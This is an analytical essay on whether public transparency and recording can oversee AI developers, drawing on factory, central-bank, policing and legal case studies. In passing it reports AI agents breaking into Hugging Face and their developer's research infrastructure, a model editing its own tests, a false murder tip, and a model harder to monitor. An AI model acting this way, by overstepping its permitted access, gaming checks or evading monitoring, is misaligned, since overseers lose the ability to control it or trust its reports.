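### Performing for the observer

A factory in southern China provides some of the best field evidence that people can work less well in full view. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, where managers could see across the whole floor. Three students worked on the production lines without telling their colleagues that they were researchers.

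Experienced workers taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, then told them to switch to the official methods whenever a manager or customer approached. One student said a trick for applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as applying them one by one. Workers hid their improvements because explaining them took time and could lead to trouble. "Everyone is happy: management sees what they want to see," one worker said. Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money by working faster.

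Bernstein then had curtains hung around two randomly chosen production lines for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so the curtains covered four of the 32 line-shifts in the study. Output on these four rose 11%, from about 216 defect-free devices an hour to 240, while the other 28 stayed at about 219. The curtains hid the workers' actions but not their results, because managers could still follow each line's output and quality on their computers. In Prat's model, this is the better arrangement when observers would misjudge the actions.

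The night shift's output rose even though its workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift, which makes it less likely that workers tried harder because they felt special. However, something peculiar to one of the two lines could have influenced the result. Workers attributed the improvement about equally to fixing temporary problems themselves, trying out new ideas, and no longer being interrupted or having to put on a show. The students counted 16 new ideas on the curtained lines in the first week.

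Workers also had to write their hourly output on a whiteboard for everyone to see, and they smoothed the figures so that they always appeared to be on target. After the curtains went up, they moved the whiteboards outside and kept smoothing those figures, but displayed the true ones on monitors inside. A visitor who relied on the whiteboards would have learned very little. AI researchers who knew the public would read their experiment logs might also write tidy entries for outsiders and keep their real notes elsewhere.

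But some of the workers' habits, such as cutting the fingertips off their protective gloves, broke rules that may have existed for good reasons. A bad shortcut in a phone factory also soon shows up as a defective phone, while an AI model may look just as good on the day of its release if a researcher skipped a safety test. Bernstein's result is therefore a good reason to let researchers experiment in private, but a weak reason to hide whether they completed the required tests.

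### More preparation and less argument

Publicity can also make people better prepared but less willing to disagree. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s, but members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts of the meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later decided to publish all future ones after a five-year delay.

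*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compared how 19 members spoke before and after the change, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, members first discussed the economy, which they had prepared for, and then discussed policy more spontaneously. After the change, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members gave longer, more scripted speeches and argued less. Greenspan had warned Congress in 1993 that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

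Publicity may not explain all of this. The economy changed over the same years, and after 1993, staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and his colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans, expecting newer members to react more because they still had reputations to build.

Newer members did react more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve. In the discussion of the economy, they increased their use of numbers by an extra 48% of the earlier average and raised a wider range of subjects. In the policy discussion, they reduced their questions by an extra 52% of the earlier average, kept to a narrower range of subjects, and became less likely to express disagreement with Greenspan.

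Newer members also gained influence over which subjects their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that better preparation did at least as much good as conformity did harm. This is plausible, but the study measured what members said, not whether they set interest rates better. Other theories predict that people who are confident in their ability will take unusual positions in public to look clever, so publicity may not always lead to conformity.

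Staff at an AI laboratory may ask fewer questions if the public can read them, and the laboratory would probably lose something important as a result. A junior researcher who wonders whether a reward is teaching the model to cheat may have no evidence yet, and might look foolish if wrong. That researcher could easily decide not to ask in a chat channel that the whole world can read, even if messages become public only after a long delay.

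Conformity can be worse when powerful people want silence. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, worked with a Vietnamese online newspaper to publicise the activities of 144 randomly chosen members of the National Assembly, and compared them with 318 others. Each of the 144 had a web page with transcripts and a scorecard, which the newspaper updated daily during the May and June 2010 session. The scorecard counted speeches and questions, including those that criticised the government.

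On average, publicity had no detectable effect on how often delegates spoke or criticised the government. But where internet use was highest, publicised delegates asked fewer questions, and their direct criticism of ministers fell more than 12% below the comparison group's. Publicised delegates were also 10% less likely to be re-elected the following year, mostly because the authorities did not renominate them or moved them to districts that were harder to win. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had responded to the web pages.

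The result for internet use is less certain than the average result, because the publicised delegates came from provinces that differed in many ways besides internet use, and the researchers call it more speculative. In *Sunshine Works*, a comment on the experiment, Anderson disputes their conclusion that publicity did harm. If the researchers are right, delegates were responding to the people who controlled their careers rather than to the people the web pages were meant for. An AI researcher who wrote in a public log that a model seemed unsafe would have a similar problem, because the employer could also read the log and would still decide promotions.

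### When observation changes nothing

A randomized trial in Washington, D.C., did not detect an effect of police body cameras on the use of force or on complaints, both of which should have fallen if cameras deterred misconduct. In 2015 and 2016, researchers and the police department randomly gave cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers, then followed them for at least seven months. Yokum and colleagues estimated that cameras increased the use of force by 74 incidents a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87, and complaints by 57, with a standard error of 41. The 95% range for the use of force runs from a fall of about 97 incidents to a rise of about 245.

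The officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year on average, compared with 14 for the others. Yokum and his colleagues think that officers may have got used to the cameras, or that bystanders' phones had already changed their behaviour as much as cameras could. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which could have hidden an effect, but neither group's record changed noticeably after the cameras arrived. The use-of-force figures came from officers' own reports, so cameras could have reduced incidents that officers never reported. The researchers think a large hidden effect is implausible.

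Officers may also have assumed, reasonably, that nobody would watch the video of an ordinary encounter unless someone complained about it. With videos averaging more than 11 minutes, 1,189 officers would have produced about 145,000 hours of footage a year, which would take more than 70 people working full time to watch. Public records of AI research would have the same weakness if staff knew that hardly anyone read them.

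Cameras have had different effects elsewhere. In trials in Britain and the United States, officers with cameras used more force at some sites and less at others. In a trial in Brazil, cameras calmed encounters between police and citizens and made police reports more accurate. The Washington trial is therefore good evidence that recording people is not enough to reliably change their behaviour, but not that cameras never work.

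People can also improve on a public measure without achieving its purpose. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader examined more data on the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows and found that one of the best-known successes of public disclosure did not hold up. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie had reported in 2003 that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. But a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

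Diners and restaurants may still have responded to the grades, as the earlier research found. Restaurants could have become better at passing inspections without making their customers much safer. An AI developer could likewise improve its public safety scores by training its models on problems that resemble the tests.

### What the more successful cases have in common

Publicity seems to work best when there is a clear standard, a simple measure, and an audience that can respond. Restaurant owners knew what inspectors would check, and diners could read the grade in a second and eat elsewhere. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee could easily show they had prepared by citing more data. But nobody could be sure at the time which interest rate was right, and newer members became less willing to argue about it. In Vietnam, delegates had public scores, but voters did not use them.

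This explanation is tentative, because the cases differ in many other ways. The Washington trial also does not fit it well. Police officers have rules about force and superiors who can punish them, yet the cameras made no measurable difference. The footage was too long to take in quickly, but that may not be the whole reason. The restaurant grades show that a simple measure can be popular and still fail to protect people.

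No experiment has tested continuous publicity on AI developers, so predictions have to rely on these other cases, which suggest that public records would best deter deliberate violations of precise rules. If a company promised never to train on its models' chains of thought, outsiders could check the training code for an obvious violation, and a manager would have reason to fear discovery. Publicity would probably help less with judgments such as whether a safety case is convincing. Researchers might respond to it by using familiar tests and avoiding unusual ideas, as in Prat's model.

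A developer could reduce this risk by publishing test results and evidence of compliance immediately but withholding records of exploratory discussions until after the model's release. Outsiders could then no longer use those records to stop a dangerous release. A few independent evaluators could read them in the meantime, though staff might then perform for the evaluators. A five-year delay did not stop the Federal Reserve's committee from becoming more scripted, so a delay of a few months might not make AI researchers much more candid.

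### Safety theatre

A company that is being watched can also shift its research towards "safety theatre", work that makes it look careful but is unlikely to find serious problems. The AI Futures Project accepts that total research transparency could encourage this by exposing embarrassing results, and expects the problem to be smaller under filtered transparency.

Suppose that a test costs a company 1 and has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault before release is worth 10, because the company can fix it. If the company can keep the result private, the test is worth running:

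0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2

If the company must publish the result, and the bad publicity from a fault costs it 12, the test is no longer worth running:

0.3 × (10 − 12) − 1 = −1.6

If nobody else will find the fault, skipping the test costs the company nothing, so it does better by not testing. If outsiders have a 60% chance of finding the fault after release, skipping the test costs an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × 12, or about 2.2, so the company does better by testing. With these numbers, the company has a reason to test only if outsiders have at least a 45% chance of finding the fault.

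Total research transparency would weaken the incentive for safety theatre if outsiders could afford good tests of their own. Requiring specific tests would also help, but companies could still choose the easiest version of each. Neither measure would do much to reveal faults that only insiders would think to look for.

If the publicity cost were 5 instead of 12, the company would gain by testing even without outside scrutiny. Customers and journalists who treat every admitted fault as a scandal raise that cost, which could make safety theatre more likely.

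### Companies that published embarrassing findings

Leading developers have continued to look for bad news. Anthropic greatly expanded its search for unauthorised access after reporting its first three cases, and later disclosed the false murder tip. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

These cases are evidence that publicity does not always make companies stop looking for faults. Companies may keep looking because they can gain trust by reporting a problem themselves, or because they expect someone else to reveal it. Some of their staff also want to find and fix dangerous faults, regardless of the effect on the company's image.

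But outsiders already knew about some of the incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, or were likely to find out. An outside request can also make a company look harder, as when Anthropic found its fourth case while gathering material for METR. OpenAI initially kept quiet about the German wiki.

The companies also chose when to publish and how to describe what had happened. They might be less willing to investigate if every transcript became public before they had worked out what it meant. Published findings also don't show which tests a company decided not to run, so a company could admit many faults and still be engaged in safety theatre.

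A developer could investigate this with an experiment like Bernstein's. It could randomly assign half of its safety teams to publish their logs and the other half to work in private, then give every team models in which an outside evaluator had planted faults. If the public teams found fewer of the unusual faults, or ran fewer tests that could embarrass the company, the worry would be justified. The evaluator would have to keep the list of faults secret and count the results, because a team that knew what to look for could convincingly fake a thorough search.

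## Privacy and coercion

An experiment that published the logs of a company's safety teams would reveal a good deal about the people on those teams as well as their tests. Public visibility could expose companies, their staff and, if AI training became cheap enough, anyone with a computer. Companies would lose valuable secrets, but they have the lawyers to sue a government that demands too much. An employee who objects may have to find another career, and members of the public might have no way to refuse.

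### What recordings reveal about staff

Under total research transparency, a public database would log everything researchers do on the computing clusters. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* lists leaked methods, safety theatre and political opposition as drawbacks, but not the loss of staff privacy. A stricter scheme could also record messages and meetings, or even individual researchers all day.

| Record | What it adds about the work | What it reveals about the person | Who else it exposes |
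|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs | Experiments, code and changes to rewards | Working hours, mistakes and absences | Hardly anyone |
| Messages and meetings | Reasons for decisions, warnings and disagreements | Opinions, friendships, health and complaints about managers | Colleagues, evaluators and job applicants |
| Full-time recording | Agreements that people make in corridors or by phone | Nearly everything | Family, friends and doctors |

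Companies already keep cluster logs, so publishing them would mainly change who could read them. That could still harm researchers. A log might show that a researcher often started runs at 3 a.m., crashed two of them, and then ran nothing for six weeks. Her manager would know that she had been ill, but a future employer might conclude that she was careless.

Records of messages and meetings could show why a team tolerated a model that edited its tests. They would also show who was short of money or furious with a manager, and a foreign intelligence service could use that information to recruit them. US labour law generally forbids employers to spy on staff who are organising a union, but a system that recorded every conversation would capture those discussions.

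Full-time recording could catch two managers agreeing in a corridor to ignore the edited tests, though they could avoid being recorded by writing notes instead. It would intrude on staff privacy far more than access to their messages and meetings would, and add much less to oversight. It would also face legal obstacles, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its being recorded. A researcher could not consent on behalf of a spouse or a doctor.

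### Threats and self-censorship

Naming staff in public records could put them in danger. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with an activist group. The company also advised them to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. That advice would do little good if a public log showed which engineers had trained a controversial model and when they were usually at work. Senior executives are already well known and can afford guards, so publication would increase the risk most for junior staff.

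Research on ordinary workplace monitoring suggests a smaller but more common harm. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. Monitoring was associated with no improvement in performance and slightly higher stress, with a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. But the employers in these studies mostly kept the data to themselves, and workers might find monitoring much more stressful if the whole world could read the data. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when employers were open about it and made it less invasive.

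People may also avoid lawful activities because someone might be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The best-known measurement is in Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. Monthly views had risen to about 3.0 million before the revelations. They fell to about 2.2 million within two months and did not fully recover over the following year.

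The timing is suggestive, and Penney found no similar fall for articles on less sensitive subjects. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism, and some of the later decline may be that interest fading. Page views also can't show why any particular reader stayed away.

AI safety staff would have more reason than most people to worry about making their searches public, because a day of them could look alarming out of context. Someone who tests whether a model will help poisoners has to read about poisons, and someone who tests monitoring has to think of ways to evade it. A researcher who expected strangers to read their searches might choose a subject that looked less suspicious, and the public would see nothing wrong in the record and not know which test had been skipped.

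### Accept recording or leave the field

Suppose a researcher has spent ten years learning to train language models. If only her employer records all staff meetings, she can accept this, ask for more money, or move to a competitor. If a law requires every frontier developer to record them, she must sign a consent form or give up the work she trained for. Her signature would then be weak evidence that she finds the terms acceptable.

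Researchers' consent to being observed has some value even when their jobs depend on it. Frontier researchers are highly paid and could find other well-paid jobs, while most monitored workers can't. Other professions also accept intrusive conditions because mistakes could hurt outsiders. Pilots fly with microphones in the cockpit, and European rules require investment firms to record phone calls about their clients' trades. If a researcher's work might endanger millions of people, she can't reasonably expect to do it entirely unobserved.

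But this argument relies on the danger to others rather than on her consent, so it only justifies recordings that would reduce the danger. It easily justifies cluster logs and plausibly justifies recorded safety meetings. A microphone in her kitchen would be much harder to justify, whatever she had signed. European regulators similarly advise in their data protection guidelines that employers can rarely rely on consent, because employees may fear the consequences of saying no.

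Some alternatives don't require recording anyone. With the legal protections that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, information can come from a whistleblower who chooses to speak or an outside expert who tests the model. These sources would miss some of what recordings would capture, but they don't intrude on staff who have done nothing wrong.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

People who only use AI could also lose some privacy. Under Plan A, some conversations with the newest models would go to safety researchers at the research datacentres. Someone would have to remove names and private details before any of these conversations reached the public database.

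The larger worry is that a more efficient method might let people train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers. Governments would then have to watch far more people than the staff of a few companies. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) discusses this kind of problem in general.

He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept such a simple idea secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

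1. At some level of technology, individuals or small groups will have an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Punishment would not deter these people, and governments could not keep the method secret or remove the materials.
4. The only reliable protection would then be to stop people while they were preparing an attack, which would require watching everyone closely in real time.
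5. Therefore, a civilisation that reached this level of technology would need near-total surveillance to avoid devastation.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

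For the second premise, he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Even if police stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attackers, eight would get through, and if each could destroy a city, the losses would be terrible.

Bostrom illustrates the fourth premise with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious activity. The officers can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But the software would have to be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly flagged each wearer once every ten years, officers would receive about 2.2 million false alarms a day.

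Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and make people bland and guarded. He gives no overall verdict, and told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He says the hypothesis counts in favour of surveillance roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true.

### Objections to Bostrom

One objection to surveillance is that very few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and those who do may be too disorganised to manage it. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess. If the true number were one in a billion, and the technology took a year of skilled work, ordinary policing might be enough. Surveillance could also drive people who resent it to violence.

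A more serious objection is that the system might itself be the worst invention in history. A government that could intercept anyone preparing an attack could also intercept anyone preparing a protest or a labor strike, so a bad government might last indefinitely. Every country would also have to take part, so the argument leads to coercing whole countries as well as individuals. Bostrom writes that a state that refused, perhaps to protect a constitutional right to privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community" if one attack could kill billions.

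Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed the costs and benefits of worldwide real-time surveillance and concluded that it is not a good idea as things stand. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends Bostrom against critics who would rely on other protections, such as protective equipment in a pandemic. The commenter argues that those protections have failed by definition if a technology is a "black ball", Bostrom's term for one that devastates civilisation by default. This is correct, but it moves the whole dispute to whether a black ball exists, and people who trust the other protections should say they doubt that one does.

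Bostrom's argument fits AI training poorly for now, because training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than glass and batteries. He recommends narrower measures for risks with such bottlenecks. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed their own machine. The equivalent for AI is monitoring large datacentres.

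He also lists AI among the technologies that might give states a strong incentive to strike first. Watching citizens would do little to reduce that danger, and he thinks surveillance could increase it, because states with more control over their own populations have historically fought bloodier wars.

### Brin's alternative

In 1998, Brin accepted that cameras would spread and argued that everyone should be able to view their feeds, including those from police offices. A later essay that shares his book's title, *The Transparent Society*, applies the idea to Bostrom's problem. It argues that if someone discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common equipment, workers in biology laboratories could watch each other and notice a moody colleague who went in at 3 a.m., even if every government failed to recognise the threat. The essay also predicts that politicians and police would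 become more trustworthy, and that people would become more tolerant once they saw how odd everyone else is.

The first commenter on the essay expected someone to build only half the system, making ordinary people transparent while the powerful kept their privacy in the name of national security. The essay's author replied that a half-built system should be rolled back completely. But the people who had kept their privacy would have the motive and the means to prevent that.

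Equal access to information would not make people equal in other ways. Another commenter asked how much it helps to watch the police when the police have all the guns, and pointed out that a large company or an organised mob can make better use of the same data than its target can. The scheme would also need some coercion, since it would make it illegal to use an obvious secret language or step out of the cameras' sight.

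Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has objected that many institutions work only because some actions are private, according to a summary in the essay's comments. If people can prove how they voted, for example, someone can pay them to vote a certain way or punish them for not doing so. An AI laboratory has similar institutions, such as anonymous hotlines and frank reviews of a colleague's safety case. Brin's scheme would destroy these along with the secrecy that protects misconduct.

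For AI oversight, Brin's principle is more useful as a limit on inspectors than as a plan for society. People who read the records of AI development should leave records of their own.

### When governments misuse the records

Some technology executives expect constant recording to make people behave. The Next Web's *Xprize founder says global surveillance is a good thing* reports that the founder, Peter Diamandis, wrote that people behave better when someone is watching. It also reports that Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, made the same prediction about citizens in 2024. Both were talking about watching the public, though Diamandis added that transparency builds trust only when "it points both ways".

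The article gives the example of Dayton, Ohio, whose policy banned the use of its licence-plate cameras for immigration enforcement. An audit found more than 7,000 such searches, and city workers covered the cameras with trash bags. At least 80 American cities have cancelled or switched off contracts with the same supplier, Flock Safety, after reports that federal agencies were using its data. Dayton discovered the abuse only because the system logged each search, which supports Brin's idea of watching the watchers. But the audit came after thousands of searches that the policy had failed to prevent.

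Krier has the same worry about Plan A. He argues that Plan A treats dangerous concentrations of power as something companies create, although states were responsible for most of the horrors of the past. He thinks the plan's monitoring is designed to catch anyone who breaks the agreement and would do little to stop officials from abusing the monitoring.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that publication would let everyone see what the government can see already. It adds that a president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls, and that the public has no way to judge whether the model was really dangerous, which public records would let people check.

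A commenter objected that using those powers now takes a lot of political capital, and that the government might lose in court. This is a good point, because monitoring equipment already installed makes the next intrusion easier. One author conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to behave badly. Publication would help expose an official who invented a pretext for shutting down a critic's experiment, but courts would still have to stop the official.

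### Compelled speech

The US Constitution limits what a government can make companies publish. Courts are most lenient with laws that require a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells, which they review under the standard from *Zauderer* (1985). For other rules about commercial speech, the government must usually show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If a law compels speech that is not commercial, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

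A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and extremism, and how many posts they had flagged. Companies that left out or misrepresented important information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. A lower court thought the reports were merely factual, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, disagreed and ruled against California under strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning that a company's beliefs do not become commercial speech just because it writes them into a policy.

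The judges thought a narrower law would still inform consumers. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk* quotes their suggestions, which included requiring companies to disclose whether they moderate certain kinds of speech, without defining those kinds, or to publish a sample of removed posts, without explaining the removals. In 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

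California has done better so far with AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, how much there was, and whether it included personal information. xAI sued, arguing that the state was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their training data.

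The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Jesus Bernal's March decision refusing to block the disclosure law. Bernal did not consider it political for a customer to want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny, as for commercial speech, and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

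xAI appealed. The state's attorney general argued that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech organisation also sides with California, because it thinks courts should be lenient with laws that give users accurate information about products. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November. Ten days later they had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

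These cases suggest that governments can more safely require companies to disclose facts about a model, such as its test scores, than their opinions. Safety frameworks fall in between, because they explain which risks a company considers unacceptable. A law requiring companies to publish employees' arguments about whether a model was dangerous would probably be harder to defend.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI wants to confine the lenient standard to rules against deceptive advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. A broad victory for the company could endanger California's and New York's frontier AI laws, as well as many disclosure rules in finance and public health.

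### Trade secrets as property

Publication can destroy a trade secret's value, and the US government may not take private property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the law let the agency disclose some of it.

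The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew that the agency might disclose the data and chose to submit it anyway in return for permission to sell.

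A law that required disclosure only of future AI research would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that published methods developed when companies could expect to keep them secret. But advance notice is not always enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients as a condition of selling there, because it considered the law a taking. Total research transparency would reveal secrets far more valuable than a list of ingredients, and a government that lost such a case might owe enormous sums.

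xAI made this argument too. Sokhansanj notes that California's law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it was enacted, which could help the company. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly general summaries without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts these, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal anything valuable. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". California's frontier act reduces the problem by allowing redactions, at the cost of telling the public less.

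### European limits on watching employees

A European developer would also have to respect its employees' right to private life. In 2007 a Romanian company spent about a week monitoring a messaging account that Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up at its request to answer customers. He had also used the account to write to his brother and his fiancée, partly about his health and sex life. The company showed him a 45-page transcript and dismissed him for using its equipment for personal purposes.

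In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee's privacy. The employee knew that his employer banned personal use of its computers, but the Romanian courts had not checked whether it had told him in advance that it might read his messages. The Court held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

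The judgment permits some monitoring but requires national courts to consider whether the employer gave clear notice, how much it read and for how long, whether it had a good reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. A company that logged changes to training code to guard against sabotage could probably satisfy these tests, but one that published every message its staff wrote would have to explain why redacted records or an outside auditor would not have been enough.

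### Roles, delays and sealed recordings

One remedy is to publish records under roles instead of names. If the log shows that "reward engineer 3" changed the reward and "safety reviewer 1" approved it, outsiders can check that a second person reviewed the change without knowing who either person is. An independent custodian could keep the list of names for investigators. Role labels protect people less well in small teams, where colleagues and rivals can often guess the names. They also work better for code than for messages, because AI models can already recognise some writers by their style.

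Delaying publication would help too. Someone angry about a model's release is less likely to threaten its engineers if the records appear two years later, and companies would have time to remove private details. But delayed records would come too late to stop a run, and staff might still be guarded in what they say, as the Federal Reserve's committee was. The most promising arrangement is probably to publish machine records quickly, with roles in place of names, and treat conversations differently.

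Aviation has long recorded pilots' conversations while limiting how the recordings are used. A cockpit voice recorder runs throughout every flight and overwrites its oldest material, keeping the last two hours on many airliners and 25 hours on newer ones. When David Warren developed the idea in Australia in the 1950s, pilots there objected that it would be used to spy on them. They and pilots elsewhere came to accept it, partly because its use was strictly limited. In the United States, accident investigators are not allowed to release the audio to the public, and they publish only the relevant parts of a transcript.

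An AI developer could record its safety meetings and internal messages in the same way. The recordings would be encrypted, and a regulator and a staff representative would each hold one of the two keys needed to open them. After a serious incident, investigators could find out whether managers had known about the edited tests. If nothing went wrong, the system would erase the recordings without anyone having opened them.

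However, an AI failure, unlike a plane crash, can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip after 72 days, and found a January break-in only in August. A system that erased recordings of staff after 90 days would still have had those from around the time of the tip, but not those from around the time of the break-in. Keeping recordings for several years would solve this, but would also give thieves more to steal and governments more to demand. The parties would have to agree in advance on which incidents justified opening the recordings, because a company would want to open them for far fewer incidents than a suspicious regulator would.

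Sealed recordings also come too late to prevent the first accident, which is a serious weakness if that accident could be catastrophic. Airlines deal with this partly by studying data from ordinary flights, such as speed and altitude, without the pilots' names. In many American programmes, only a gatekeeper, usually from the pilots' union, can identify a crew and ask what happened. An AI developer could let outsiders study its training logs on similar terms, with a gatekeeper who could identify "reward engineer 3" and ask why the reward had changed.

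## Whether anyone can act on what they see

A gatekeeper who learned why "reward engineer 3" had changed a reward could not order the company to change it back. Someone else would have to do that, and the training run would continue in the meantime. If a danger became visible on day 20 of a 60-day run, anyone who wanted to stop the run would have 40 days to do so.

### Who can respond

| Who | What they can do | How quickly | Main limit |
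|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Object, refuse to work on a run, resign, alert outsiders | The same day | The company can carry on without them |
| Customers | Cancel contracts | Days to months | A model in training has no customers yet |
| Investors | Sell shares, put pressure on the board | Minutes to weeks | They mostly respond to threats to their money |
| Rival developers | Slow down as well | Days to months | Each may gain by going ahead alone |
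| Regulators and attorneys general | Demand documents, seek fines, sue | Weeks to months | Few can order a halt themselves |
| Courts | Order a company to stop | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Somebody has to bring a case under an existing law |
| Legislatures | Create new powers | Months to years | A few opponents can block a bill |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that staff objections and public outrage are needed because there often won't be time to wait for governments. He thinks companies give way to this pressure partly because they fear losing staff and having trouble hiring. OpenAI's reversal over Kokotajlo's equity fits this explanation, but that dispute was about a contract, and abandoning an expensive training run would cost a company far more.

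Investors can act even faster. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in a personal scandal in November 2026. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left, following pressure from President Trump. A danger that falls mainly on people outside a company might affect its share price much less.

### A complaint under California's frontier act

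In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its published safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke California's frontier AI act, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the watchdog saw no sign OpenAI had added them. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said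 he did not find the wording ambiguous.

Outsiders were able to notice a possible violation and judge it against a standard using published documents alone. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the act, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No ruling or penalty has become public in the ten months since. OpenAI has released several more capable models in that time, so a fine now would punish the company for a model it has already replaced.

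### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

California responded more forcefully to the break-in at Hugging Face, although it still took four months to go to court.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Hugging Face's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the attack | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 5 days |
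| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 7 days |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 18 days |
| September | California announces an investigation | 7 to 11 weeks |
| About 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | 11 weeks |
| 16 November | California sues | 18 weeks |

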